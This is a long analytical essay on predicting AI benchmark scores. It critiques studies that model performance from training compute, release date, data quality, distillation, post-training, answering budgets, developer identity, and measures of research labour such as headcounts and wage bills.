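The search for features also used the results it was meant to predict. Each benchmark has a single list of selected features, which implies that the search drew on all the models, including those that later served as held-out cases. Because the search kept only features that lowered the error, the longer list was almost certain to do at least as well as the shorter one. If all of the roughly 50 candidate features were useless and unrelated to one another, the best would still appear to explain about 7% of the leftover variance in an ordinary regression on 92 models, which would lower the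 typical error by 3% to 4%. Cross-validation removes part of this false gain, but the improvements of only 3% on two benchmarks are weak evidence that the added features help. The 28% improvement on Lambada is much too large to come from the search alone.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 random seeds and found a statistically significant improvement on every benchmark. The seeds only reshuffle the same 92 models, so the test rules out a lucky shuffle, but a different set of models might still give a different result.

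The folds were also random, and the sample contains many closely related models, including 17 from EleutherAI's Pythia family. A few architectural details can identify a family almost as well as its name, so the trees may be learning which developers do well rather than which designs do. Trees also can't extrapolate, so they predict much the same performance for a model larger than any in the sample as for the largest ones in it. Liu and colleagues say they chose the method for prediction within the observed range, but a forecast of the next frontier model nearly always goes beyond that range.

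Early results from a training run seem more informative than a description of the recipe. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy and token-by-token losses so far in training. The average error across 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, 44% lower than that of a logistic scaling law. A forecaster can use the method only once training has begun. Liu and colleagues used different tasks and a different baseline, so the two papers' percentages are only roughly comparable.

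### Data quality

The loss formula that Ho and colleagues used counts every token equally, whether it comes from a textbook or from spam. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality parameter, Q, to a formula of that kind. They deliberately corrupted training text to different degrees, so they knew the quality of each dataset, and found that the effective amount of data fell less than proportionally as quality fell. A simple formula with this property is:

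effective D = D · Q^g, with g between 0 and 1

If g were 0.5, halving the quality would reduce the effective data by about 29%. The fitted law also matched results that were not used to fit it. But nobody knows Q for an ordinary collection of web pages. A forecaster would have to estimate it by training small models on each dataset and hope that the datasets rank the same way for large ones.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined seven training recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and switching recipes between the same years reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to a factor of 44, but the measured joint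 gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. A formula with separate terms for data and recipe would therefore need another term for the overlap between them.

The baseline's date term already includes the average yearly improvement in data, so knowing the dataset helps when that dataset departs from the trend. The Pile, for example, produced much worse scores than the older OpenWebText, although a forecast from the date alone would have favoured the Pile. This is probably because the Pile is a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, which are little help with the benchmarks' everyday questions.

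These models used less than a millionth of the compute of Llama 3.1-405B, and careful filtering may matter less at larger scale. A large model can absorb more text of mixed quality, and strict filtering would leave too little text to train it. A 2024 comparison cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The makers of DCLM, a newer dataset, claimed a tenfold gain. A threefold gain in compute efficiency would raise a score from 50% to 59%, using the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues estimated.

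### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can raise scores with very little extra compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Distillation gave a several-fold saving in pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond and a saving of multiple orders of magnitude on the MATH benchmark. The author tentatively estimates a several-fold saving for broad ability.

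How much of the teacher's performance a student model keeps depends on the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, scored 97% on MATH and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 94% and 62%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 84% and 34%. The smallest student kept most of the teacher's performance in mathematics but scored only 9 points above chance on the science questions.

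The simplest way to add distillation to the formula is a variable that equals 1 for students and 0 for other models, but its coefficient would depend on how the analyst counts compute. According to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, matching a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that took nearly 60,000 times more compute. The larger model uses only about 22 billion parameters for each token, less than three times as many as the student. Training compute is proportional to the parameters in use times the number of tokens, so the student would have to have seen roughly 20,000 times less text. That is plausible only if the count includes the distillation step but not the student's own pre-training. Adding pre-training would shrink the gap greatly, and adding a share of the teacher's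 compute would shrink it further.

The effect also varies with the size of the student. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared students trained on a teacher's full reasoning with students trained on the same teacher's ordinary answers. The reasoning texts were 5 to 20 times longer, so training on them took more compute. Below 7 billion parameters, training a larger model on ordinary answers was a better use of the same compute. The formula would therefore need a term that multiplies distillation by student size, in addition to the yes-or-no variable.

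Even a carefully estimated coefficient for distillation may not stay accurate. *How distillation is used today* argues that distillation contributes less as developers do more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Outsiders often can't tell whether the developer of a closed frontier model used distillation at all. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that analysts would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data to isolate its effect, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The think tank adds that the usual sign of distillation, strong scores in science and coding but weaker scores elsewhere, is equally consistent with a developer having prioritised those subjects.

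### Post-training

Post-training covers what a developer does to a base model before release. One form, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, produced the reasoning models of late 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the gain from this training as an equivalent increase in pre-training compute. A sigmoid fitted to the scores of OpenAI's models against their compute implies that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1, its reasoning counterpart, on GPQA Diamond. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, the central estimate was about 10 times as much, with a range of about 1 to 100. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

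In the formula, this becomes another yes-or-no variable:

logit(score) = a + b · log(compute) + c · date + r · reasoning

A tenfold gain in compute is worth b, so r would be about equal to b. But one value of r can't fit every test. For one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the equivalent gain in compute was four times as large on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. Nobody could have estimated r before the first reasoning models existed, so although the variable explains past scores well, it would not have helped a forecaster in early 2024.

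Without such a variable, the baseline can rank models in the wrong order. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

Among open models, the importance of post-training also varies by task. Zhang and colleagues found that base models score close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but well below them on competition mathematics and on following instructions. The best post-trained score also rises steadily with pre-training compute, whereas a larger base model sometimes scores lower than a smaller one. They estimate that good post-training can bring a base model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5. On many tests, a forecaster may therefore need no variable for post-training to predict the best score possible with a given amount of compute. Predicting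 a particular model's score is harder, because it depends on how close the developer comes to that limit.

### Compute used when answering

A reasoning model can use more or less compute to answer a question, and none of it counts as training compute. Epoch AI estimated that longer thinking accounts for roughly half of the gain from reasoning on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about three out of a total factor of ten. The same model can therefore have many different scores, depending on how long it thinks. The baseline predicts only one score for each release date and amount of training compute, so its prediction can be right for at most one length of thinking.

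AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how much the budget matters. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave AI agents different limits on the number of tokens they could use per task. On software engineering benchmarks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On a suite of cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI had earlier found that success on its cyber tests rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, which suggests adding a logarithmic term:

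logit(score) = a + b · log(compute) + c · date + e · log(answering tokens)

Here e is the gain from a tenfold increase in the token budget. A constant e would still be wrong, since AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. With 2.5 million tokens, the best current models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take 14 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, so the yearly gain, c, depends on the budget too. If evaluators raise their token limits from one year to the next, forecasters who leave the budget out of the formula will mistake the effect of the extra tokens for improvement in the models.

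Many published scores come from budgets too small to show what a model can do. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives several examples, including PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to improve a language model. Several agents stop after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tend to score higher. More tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model that AISI tried reached a plateau within its usual budget. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes the gains in most experiments as logarithmic at best and the overall returns as still uncertain.

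*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets instead of a single score. The answering budget has an advantage over most other variables added to a forecast because the forecaster can choose it. A forecaster who asks about the best score at 10 million tokens per task sets the budget, just as they set the date. Tokens measure compute only roughly, though, because larger models use more compute per token.

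### Design choices and research labour

Outsiders lack data on the other variables for most frontier models. Liu and colleagues could include only models with published parameter and token counts, and many of those had no breakdown of their training text. Developers so rarely disclose how much compute they use for post-training that Epoch AI could not work out a trend. Forecasting a model's performance before it exists also requires these details, which the developer may not have decided yet.

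Many of these variables result from research labour. Researchers write the filters that clean the data, devise the problems for reinforcement learning and run the experiments that decide between designs. Statisticians call such variables mediators, because labour affects the score through them.

Suppose that doubling a developer's research staff would raise its scores by 0.3 logits at the same compute and date, with 0.2 coming from better data and post-training and 0.1 from improvements that nobody has recorded. If the formula already includes data and post-training, the estimated gain from doubling labour will be only 0.1. The extra staff would still produce the full 0.3, but a forecaster who already knew about the data and post-training would gain little by counting researchers too.

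Forecasters seldom know the data, design and training choices behind frontier models, so a developer's staff count might partly stand in for them. It would be an imperfect substitute because it would miss the work companies buy from people they don't employ. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. A staff count would also miss the research a small team benefits from when it distils another company's model. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) suggests that Chinese developers prefer distillation to hiring human experts because it is vastly cheaper and gives much of the same quality.

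## How much the developer's identity predicts

Outsiders rarely know what data or training methods a company used for its latest model, but they nearly always know who released it. If some developers reliably get better results than others from the same compute, the name alone should improve a forecast. The name might also partly reflect research labour, since a company's staff may be why its models are unusually good. The main evidence comes from Mertens and colleagues, who asked whether leading developers have a "secret sauce" that others lack.

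### The equation and its units

Written out in full, their formula is:

logit(score) = a + b · log(compute) + period + developer + residual

The developer term has one value for each of ten named companies. All other developers are sorted into three groups by the average compute of their models, and each group has one value. Economists call this a fixed effect because a developer's value is the same for all its models, whatever their size or date. The first period and the group of small developers have a value of zero, and the other values are relative to them.

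Like the baseline's date term, each of these effects is equivalent to multiplying a model's compute, in this case by:

M = 10^(effect / b)

For the last period, 10^(0.692/0.789) gives the 7.5-fold gain in efficiency mentioned earlier. The table applies the same conversion to the ten companies.

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
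| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

Nvidia and Microsoft's 61-fold advantage is relative to small developers, many of them non-profits. Among the named companies, the highest is about 27 times the lowest, or about 13 times if Nvidia and Microsoft are excluded.

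Models from a single developer differ even more. The 41-fold gap in the residuals remains after the formula accounts for the developer, so it measures how unevenly the same companies perform from one model to the next. On MATH Level 5, the gap is 186-fold. Some of that unevenness comes from companies building models for particular subjects, and some from errors in the compute figures.

The estimated effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the three best-known closed developers, are very uncertain, and each is only about 1.2 standard errors from zero. Holding b fixed, a 95% interval for OpenAI's multiple runs from about 0.2 to 550. The uncertainty is probably this large because the three companies' models use far more compute than those of the small developers, so any error in b also changes the estimated developer effect. If a company's models use 4,000 times as much compute as the reference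 group's, an error of one standard error in b (0.19) shifts the company's effect by about 0.7.

That error mostly cancels when two companies train models of similar size. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore be compared more reliably with each other than with the small developers, and their multiples differ by a factor of only 1.2. The standard errors for Nvidia and Microsoft are very small, and probably too small. Mertens and colleagues calculated them by grouping errors by developer, which tends to understate the uncertainty of a term that applies to just one group, because the fit forces that group's residuals to average zero.

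### How much of the variation belongs to the developer

Dividing R² among the factors is difficult because they overlap. Suppose compute alone explains 50% of the variation, the developer alone 30%, and the two together 60%. If compute goes into the formula first, it gets 50 percentage points and the developer gets 10. If the developer goes in first, each gets 30.

The Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. In this example, it gives compute 40 points and the developer 20. Mertens and colleagues had three factors, which can be added in six orders.

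| Share of variation in scores | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 32% | 45% |
| Developer and release period together | 21% | 19% |
| Unexplained | 47% | 36% |

The developer accounts for most of the middle row. Mertens and colleagues put its share at 14–18%. When they split the 122 models in half by size, the developer's share rose to as much as 34%, partly because compute varies less within each half and so explains less of the difference in performance. These shares would change with a different collection of models.

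A forecaster who already has compute and date needs to know how much the developer's name adds on top of those two. In the example above, it adds 10 points, although its Shapley share is 20. If it added 14 to 18 points on top of them in the full sample, its partial R² would be 23–28% and the typical error would fall by 12–15%, about the same as the median gain that Liu and colleagues got from data and design features. The true figure is probably lower, because large companies also train large models, so the name carries some of the same information as compute.

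### Errors in the compute figures

The top and bottom of the developer ranking depend heavily on how the study counts compute. Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro after correction for guessing. The study gives its training compute as 10^21.4 FLOP, about 50 times less than Google's Flan-UL2 used to reach that level in early 2023. It attributes this reduction about equally to shared progress and to the developer.

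But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model it had trained on 8 trillion tokens, then retraining the smaller model on 94 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the retraining took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the study's figure covers only that step. Training the parent model took roughly 300 times as much. Microsoft's small Phi models, which relied heavily on synthetic text from larger models, probably also benefit from uncounted compute.

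DeepSeek has the opposite problem, because the study overstates the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. It lists 10^25.8 FLOP, the result of applying the usual formula to all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18 times less. At a slope of 0.789, that correction alone lowers the model's predicted performance by 1.0 logits. If the study treated DeepSeek's other mixture-of-experts models in the same way, the company's place at the bottom of the ranking is an artefact of overstated compute.

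The ranking also changes with model size. When the fit includes only the larger half of the major developers' models, Nvidia falls from first place to last, at least 2.0 logits below each of the other nine companies at equal compute. Nvidia may have only a few large models in the sample, but a forecaster who applied its full-sample effect to a large Nvidia model would have greatly overestimated that model's performance.

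### What drove progress at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also used the formula to explain how the best score rose from 30.2%, for Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period, to 84.6%, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. They attribute +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the difference between OpenAI and Meta, and −1.3 to factors specific to the two models. By this account, compute alone would have raised the score to about 89%, higher than GPT-4.5's score.

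The result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not published. The study took estimated parameter and token counts for 16 closed models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. For GPT-4.5, these imply about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 190 times Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4, which came out two years earlier. At the usual fivefold yearly growth, compute would have risen 25-fold, to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

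The table shows how the explanation changes with this lower figure, and how it changes with coefficients from the fit to larger models, where b is only 0.467. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Contribution to the rise in log-odds | Published | With 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 | With the fit to larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
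| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Model-specific | −1.3 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

Compute contributes the most in every column, but the developer's contribution more than doubles in the last one. The large negative figure for GPT-4.5 itself may also be due more to an error in the compute estimate than to the model. If the estimate is too high, the formula predicts better performance than GPT-4.5 should achieve, and the shortfall is counted as inefficiency.

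Mertens and colleagues checked their findings by repeating the analysis without the 16 estimated models. The top model is then DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2%, and they attribute 1.5 of its log-odds gain over Llama 2 70B to compute. (The score rises by 1.8 in log-odds, but their table lists a total of 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5.) Correcting DeepSeek-V3's compute while keeping the slope unchanged reduces compute's contribution from 1.5 to 0.5. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the gain, so this check gives little support to the claim that compute dominates at the frontier.

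The study's best-known figure, that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance, comes from a different calculation, which divides up the score of a single model instead of the change between two. Compute's share is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the size of the term b · log(compute), which in turn depends on the amount of compute chosen to count as zero. The published coefficients reproduce the 77% and 88% if zero is set at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Other choices are equally legitimate and give very different shares.

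| Compute that counts as zero | Compute's share, Llama 2 70B | Compute's share, GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | 93% | 95% |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 77% | 88% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 34% | 78% |

The data are not enough to determine which row is right. Comparing two models avoids this problem because subtracting one score from the other cancels the zero point.

### Using the developer's name in a forecast

Mertens and colleagues calculated every R² in the study on the same models they used to fit the formula. In the appendices, they vary the shape of the curve, the time periods, the sample and the benchmark, and the developer effects stay similar when quarters or a smooth monthly trend replace the three periods. None of these checks tests the formula on models left out of the fit. A held-out test would estimate each developer's effect from its earlier models and then predict the performance of its next model.

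The spread of the published estimates gives a rough idea of how such a test might turn out. Among the ten named companies, the developer effects have a standard deviation of about 0.36 logits. The 41-fold gap between models of the same developer implies a standard deviation of about 0.50 for the residuals, if they follow a bell curve. One good model may therefore be a lucky result and not a sign of a good developer, and a sensible forecaster would count only part of it:

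weight = k / (k + 0.50² / 0.36²)

Here k is the number of the developer's earlier models, and the weight is the fraction of those models' average advantage that the forecaster should expect the next model to have.

| Earlier models from the developer | Weight on their average advantage | Fall in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6% |
| 3 | 62% | 11% |
| Very many | 100% | 19% |

These estimated gains are optimistic. Part of the spread between developers comes from estimation error and the miscounted compute described above, and fine-tuned variants of one base model aren't independent evidence. The calculation also assumes that a developer's advantage lasts. Mertens and colleagues had too few models from each company to test this, and any change over time is included in their residuals.

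They also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data did not cover the compute used when answering. Adding these models back does not change the Shapley shares, but progress at the frontier then appears to depend less on compute. The frontier has since moved to reasoning models, so effects estimated up to March 2025 may be weak evidence about the same companies today.

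A developer's standing can change quickly, as Google's did in 2026. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, were leaving Google. The research firm SemiAnalysis later judged that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was "no longer a frontier lab", citing departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of compute.

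Test results published on 30 September gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 53 on a combined index of benchmarks, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash series had scored 30. Argon's score may partly reflect the compute it used when answering, since it generated 62,000 tokens per task on average, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

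A developer effect estimated from Google's earlier models would not have predicted most of the jump in Gemini 4 Argon's score. Google credited the above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, according to the news site Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). That explanation does not involve AI speeding up Google's research, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development among its main findings.

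The baseline already accounts for the first of these causes if the extra compute went into training Argon, but not if it went into research experiments. "Organisational investment" could mean more staff, better staff or simply a higher priority for the project, and a forecaster has no way to measure it. The case also does not show that the departures were harmless, because much of the work behind Argon may have come from people who had since left.

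Anthropic's rate of progress has changed too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's research between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check most of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

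A fixed effect raises or lowers a developer's scores by a constant amount, so it can't capture a change in how fast the developer's models improve. If a company's models had been improving by 0.5 logits a year at constant compute and that rate doubled, a forecast that was accurate at the start would be 0.5 logits too low after a year. It might predict 50% for a model that scored 62%.

### Why a developer effect is not a labour effect

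A developer effect combines everything a company's models have in common. This includes the number and skill of its researchers, but also its data, its software tools, its access to stronger models for distillation, and any consistent error in its compute figures. Nvidia's multiple of 61 would be a poor measure of its researchers' skill because the study left out so much of Minitron's training.

A developer's measured advantage also reflects its experiment compute, which companies use for research runs rather than for the final training of a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers can't find out which ideas work without the compute to test them. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli estimates that the share falls below half after allowing for the extra experiment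 compute that the company would have had reason to buy as its researchers became more productive. The estimates differ this much even for a company that METR studied from the inside, so a single number per developer can't show how much of its advantage comes from labour.

If each company has only one staff figure, a formula that includes both the developer and its labour can't separate their effects, because the developer term already accounts for that figure. Labour can then improve the prediction only through changes within a company, such as a laboratory doubling its research staff between two models. Measuring those changes requires a staff count for each date.

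The alternative is to drop the developer term and test whether staff numbers account for the differences between companies. Mertens and colleagues ran a regression of this kind, using the typical size of each developer's models instead of staff numbers. Developers whose models were ten times larger had compute multiples 6.6 points lower, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. A regression on staff numbers would have the same problem. With ten developers, staff numbers would need to explain about 44% of the variation between them for a test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship.

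Staff numbers would still have one advantage over developer names, because a forecaster could use them, if known, before a company releases its first model. A company that has never released a model has no estimated developer effect, so the forecaster can at best assign it the average of some group.

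## How research labour can be measured

A staff number can improve a forecast only if it reflects the work behind a particular model. With perfect records, a forecaster would add up the hours each person spent on the model before its release and weight each hour by the person's skill:

labour = Σ (hours × skill)

AI companies don't publish such records, so anyone who wants to test the effect of labour has to choose a substitute.

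| Measure | What it captures | Who publishes it | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and contributor lists | People credited for one model | Some developers, in technical reports | No hours, and rules for credit differ |
| Company headcount | Everyone on the payroll | Companies, the press, market-research firms | Includes sales, legal and support staff |
| Researcher headcount | Research and engineering staff | Hardly anyone | Job titles differ between companies |
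| Hours | Time spent on one model | Nobody | Would need internal time records |
| Wage bill | Staff time weighted by pay | Companies, in accounts and filings | Rises with pay and share prices |

### Counting people

Contributor lists are the closest match to benchmark scores, because both describe a single model. Some lists also show what people did. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 groups contributors by task, and DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3 lists research and engineering staff separately from data annotators. But the lists do not state how long each person worked. If a developer credits 200 people for a nine-month project, and each spent between a tenth and all of their time on it, the project took between 15 and 150 person-years.

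Company headcounts go back further and cover developers that publish no lists. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses headcounts for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to test whether labour can replace compute in AI research. The figures come from PitchBook, a market-research firm, which provides roughly one count a year for each company and does not separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff.

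Whitfill and Wu point out that this does no harm if researchers are a constant share of the staff. In logarithms:

log(researchers) = log(all staff) + log(researchers' share)

If researchers are a constant share of a company's staff, using total headcount in place of research staff changes only the constant in the forecasting formula. But if a company triples in size while researchers' share falls from 60% to 40%, its research staff only doubles. The share may well be falling, because AI companies now have products to sell. Epoch AI's analysis of job postings found growth concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. Job postings don't show researchers' share of current staff, however, because they list only the roles a company wants to fill.

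Epoch AI also keeps a public database of headcounts taken from company statements and press reports. It aims to count full-time, permanent staff and leaves out groups such as part-time data contractors. For Google, it counts only the main AI division, Google DeepMind. OpenAI's count includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside that division, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Google DeepMind's count also jumps at the merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, although the merger only combined two existing teams.

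### How far the headcounts disagree

All the sources show rapid growth. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, by Akash Pasricha, reports that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Epoch AI's estimate of two- to threefold yearly growth, mentioned earlier, covers total staff, not just researchers.

The sources disagree much more about how many people each company employs. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* collected counts up to about September 2025, mostly from market-research firms. Its author later compared the results with Epoch AI's data by projecting both to 2027. The last column below shows the headcounts that Epoch AI's data implied for September 2025, calculated backwards from those projections.

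| Company | Market-research counts | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,400 staff, growing 2.0-fold a year | about 2,800, growing 1.7-fold |
| Anthropic | 2,300 staff, growing 2.4-fold | about 1,900, growing 3-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 6,700 staff, growing 1.4-fold | no comparison given |

The two figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of 2.6. Market-research firms don't publish their methods, and Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has cautioned against the higher numbers.

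Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its headcount therefore grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. At a steady rate, it would have had about 2,000 employees in September 2025, which is closer to Epoch AI's figure than to the market-research one.

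I would trust the lower counts, although one company is weak evidence. The PitchBook figures that Whitfill and Wu used may also be too high. Overcounting every company by the same factor would only add a constant to the logarithms, but overcounting OpenAI by a factor of 2.6 and Anthropic by 1.2 would distort any comparison between them.

Uncertainty about dates adds further error. Epoch AI warns that a headcount reported on a given day may be months old. If a company's staff triples every year, a count that is six months old is 42% too low. Some market-research counts give only a year, and *Trends in economic inputs to AI* assigns these to 1 July. Choosing another date can change the estimated annual growth factor by 0.4, for example from 2 to 2.4.

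### Wage bills

A wage bill gives more weight to people who earn more, so it makes some allowance for seniority and talent. Dividing it by a standard wage converts it into a number of workers:

wage-weighted labour = total pay / standard wage

For example, ten senior researchers paid $2 million a year each and 30 juniors paid $500,000 each cost $35 million a year in total. The headcount is 40, but weighting by wages gives the equivalent of 70 juniors. This weighting counts one senior as four juniors, which is right only if pay is proportional to what people contribute.

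Wage data are scarce. Whitfill and Wu took total staff costs from DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and from OpenAI's for 2016–2018, when it was a nonprofit. They divided these by headcount to get an average wage, so overcounting staff would make wages look too low. For the other companies and years, they estimated a mid-level research scientist's pay from job postings, salary websites and news reports, assuming that salary made up 40% of total pay. They used these wages as the price of labour, not to measure skill, so their labour variable counts every employee equally.

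Anthropic's recent accounts illustrate how badly a wage bill can track skill. EconoTimes reports personnel costs of $3.15 billion for the first half of 2026, 5.9 times the figure for a year earlier. If headcount grew at the steady rate calculated above, the monthly cost per employee rose from about $75,000 to $160,000 over that year. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives a monthly cost of $107,000 per employee for the third quarter, which matches the quarter's costs divided by the headcount at its end. Dividing by the estimated average headcount gives about $120,000.

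If both reports count the same costs, pay per employee doubled in a year and then fell by a quarter within months. The skill of the staff can't have changed like that. Stock accounted for $1.9 billion of the $2.6 billion rise in first-half costs, and the cost of stock depends on the company's valuation and on when its accountants record the expense. Individual deals can distort the measure too. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. At $500,000 a year for a junior, that package would count as more than 2,000 junior person-years.

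Wage bills are more useful for comparing what companies spend on people and on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. In the first half of 2026, staff accounted for 26% of Anthropic's combined spending on personnel and compute. That figure includes non-research staff and compute used to serve customers.

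Anthropic used most of its compute budget for research and development and less than a third to serve customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If two thirds of the compute budget went to research and every employee counted as a researcher, staff would account for about 35% of research spending. The true share is probably lower, because many employees are not researchers.

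Staff costs as a share of combined spending on staff and compute can also change quickly. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with an average of $4.5 billion a quarter in the first half. Staff costs rose by about 8% from their first-half quarterly average, so their share fell to about 15%.

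### Adjusting for skill

Sevilla asked for a measure of labour that accounts for seniority and talent. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) builds such a measure from researchers' publication records to estimate how much labour and compute each contributed to progress in computer vision.

The researchers took machine learning papers posted on a public preprint server between 1993 and 2021 and matched their authors to a citation database. They matched 90% of the authors, and 96% of the 300 matches they checked were correct. The database gave them each author's number of publications, citations and h-index for each year. (A researcher with an h-index of 10 has ten papers with at least ten citations each.) They added the grant funding of each author's department and institution, the institution's ranking, and the influence of the journals and conferences.

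They then trained a neural network on 49,251 papers. Its first part, the encoder, reduces everything it receives about a paper's authors to a single number, h, which stands for the human capital of the team. The second part uses h and the publication date to predict how many citations the paper will get and how highly its journal or conference ranks. Simplified slightly, the two parts are:

h = f(authors' records)

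outcome = a + b · h + c · date

The encoder f can take almost any shape, but the formula that predicts each outcome from h is a straight line. All the information about the authors has to pass through h, so training pushes the encoder to put whatever best predicts citations and venue rank into that one number. After training, the analyst can give the encoder any paper's authors and read off h.

According to the paper's main text, h explained more than 55% of the variation in each outcome on 4,081 papers left out of training (the introduction gives 60–80%). This was four to five times as much as the h-index, past citations or the number of past publications explained, which implies about 11–14% for each of those measures.

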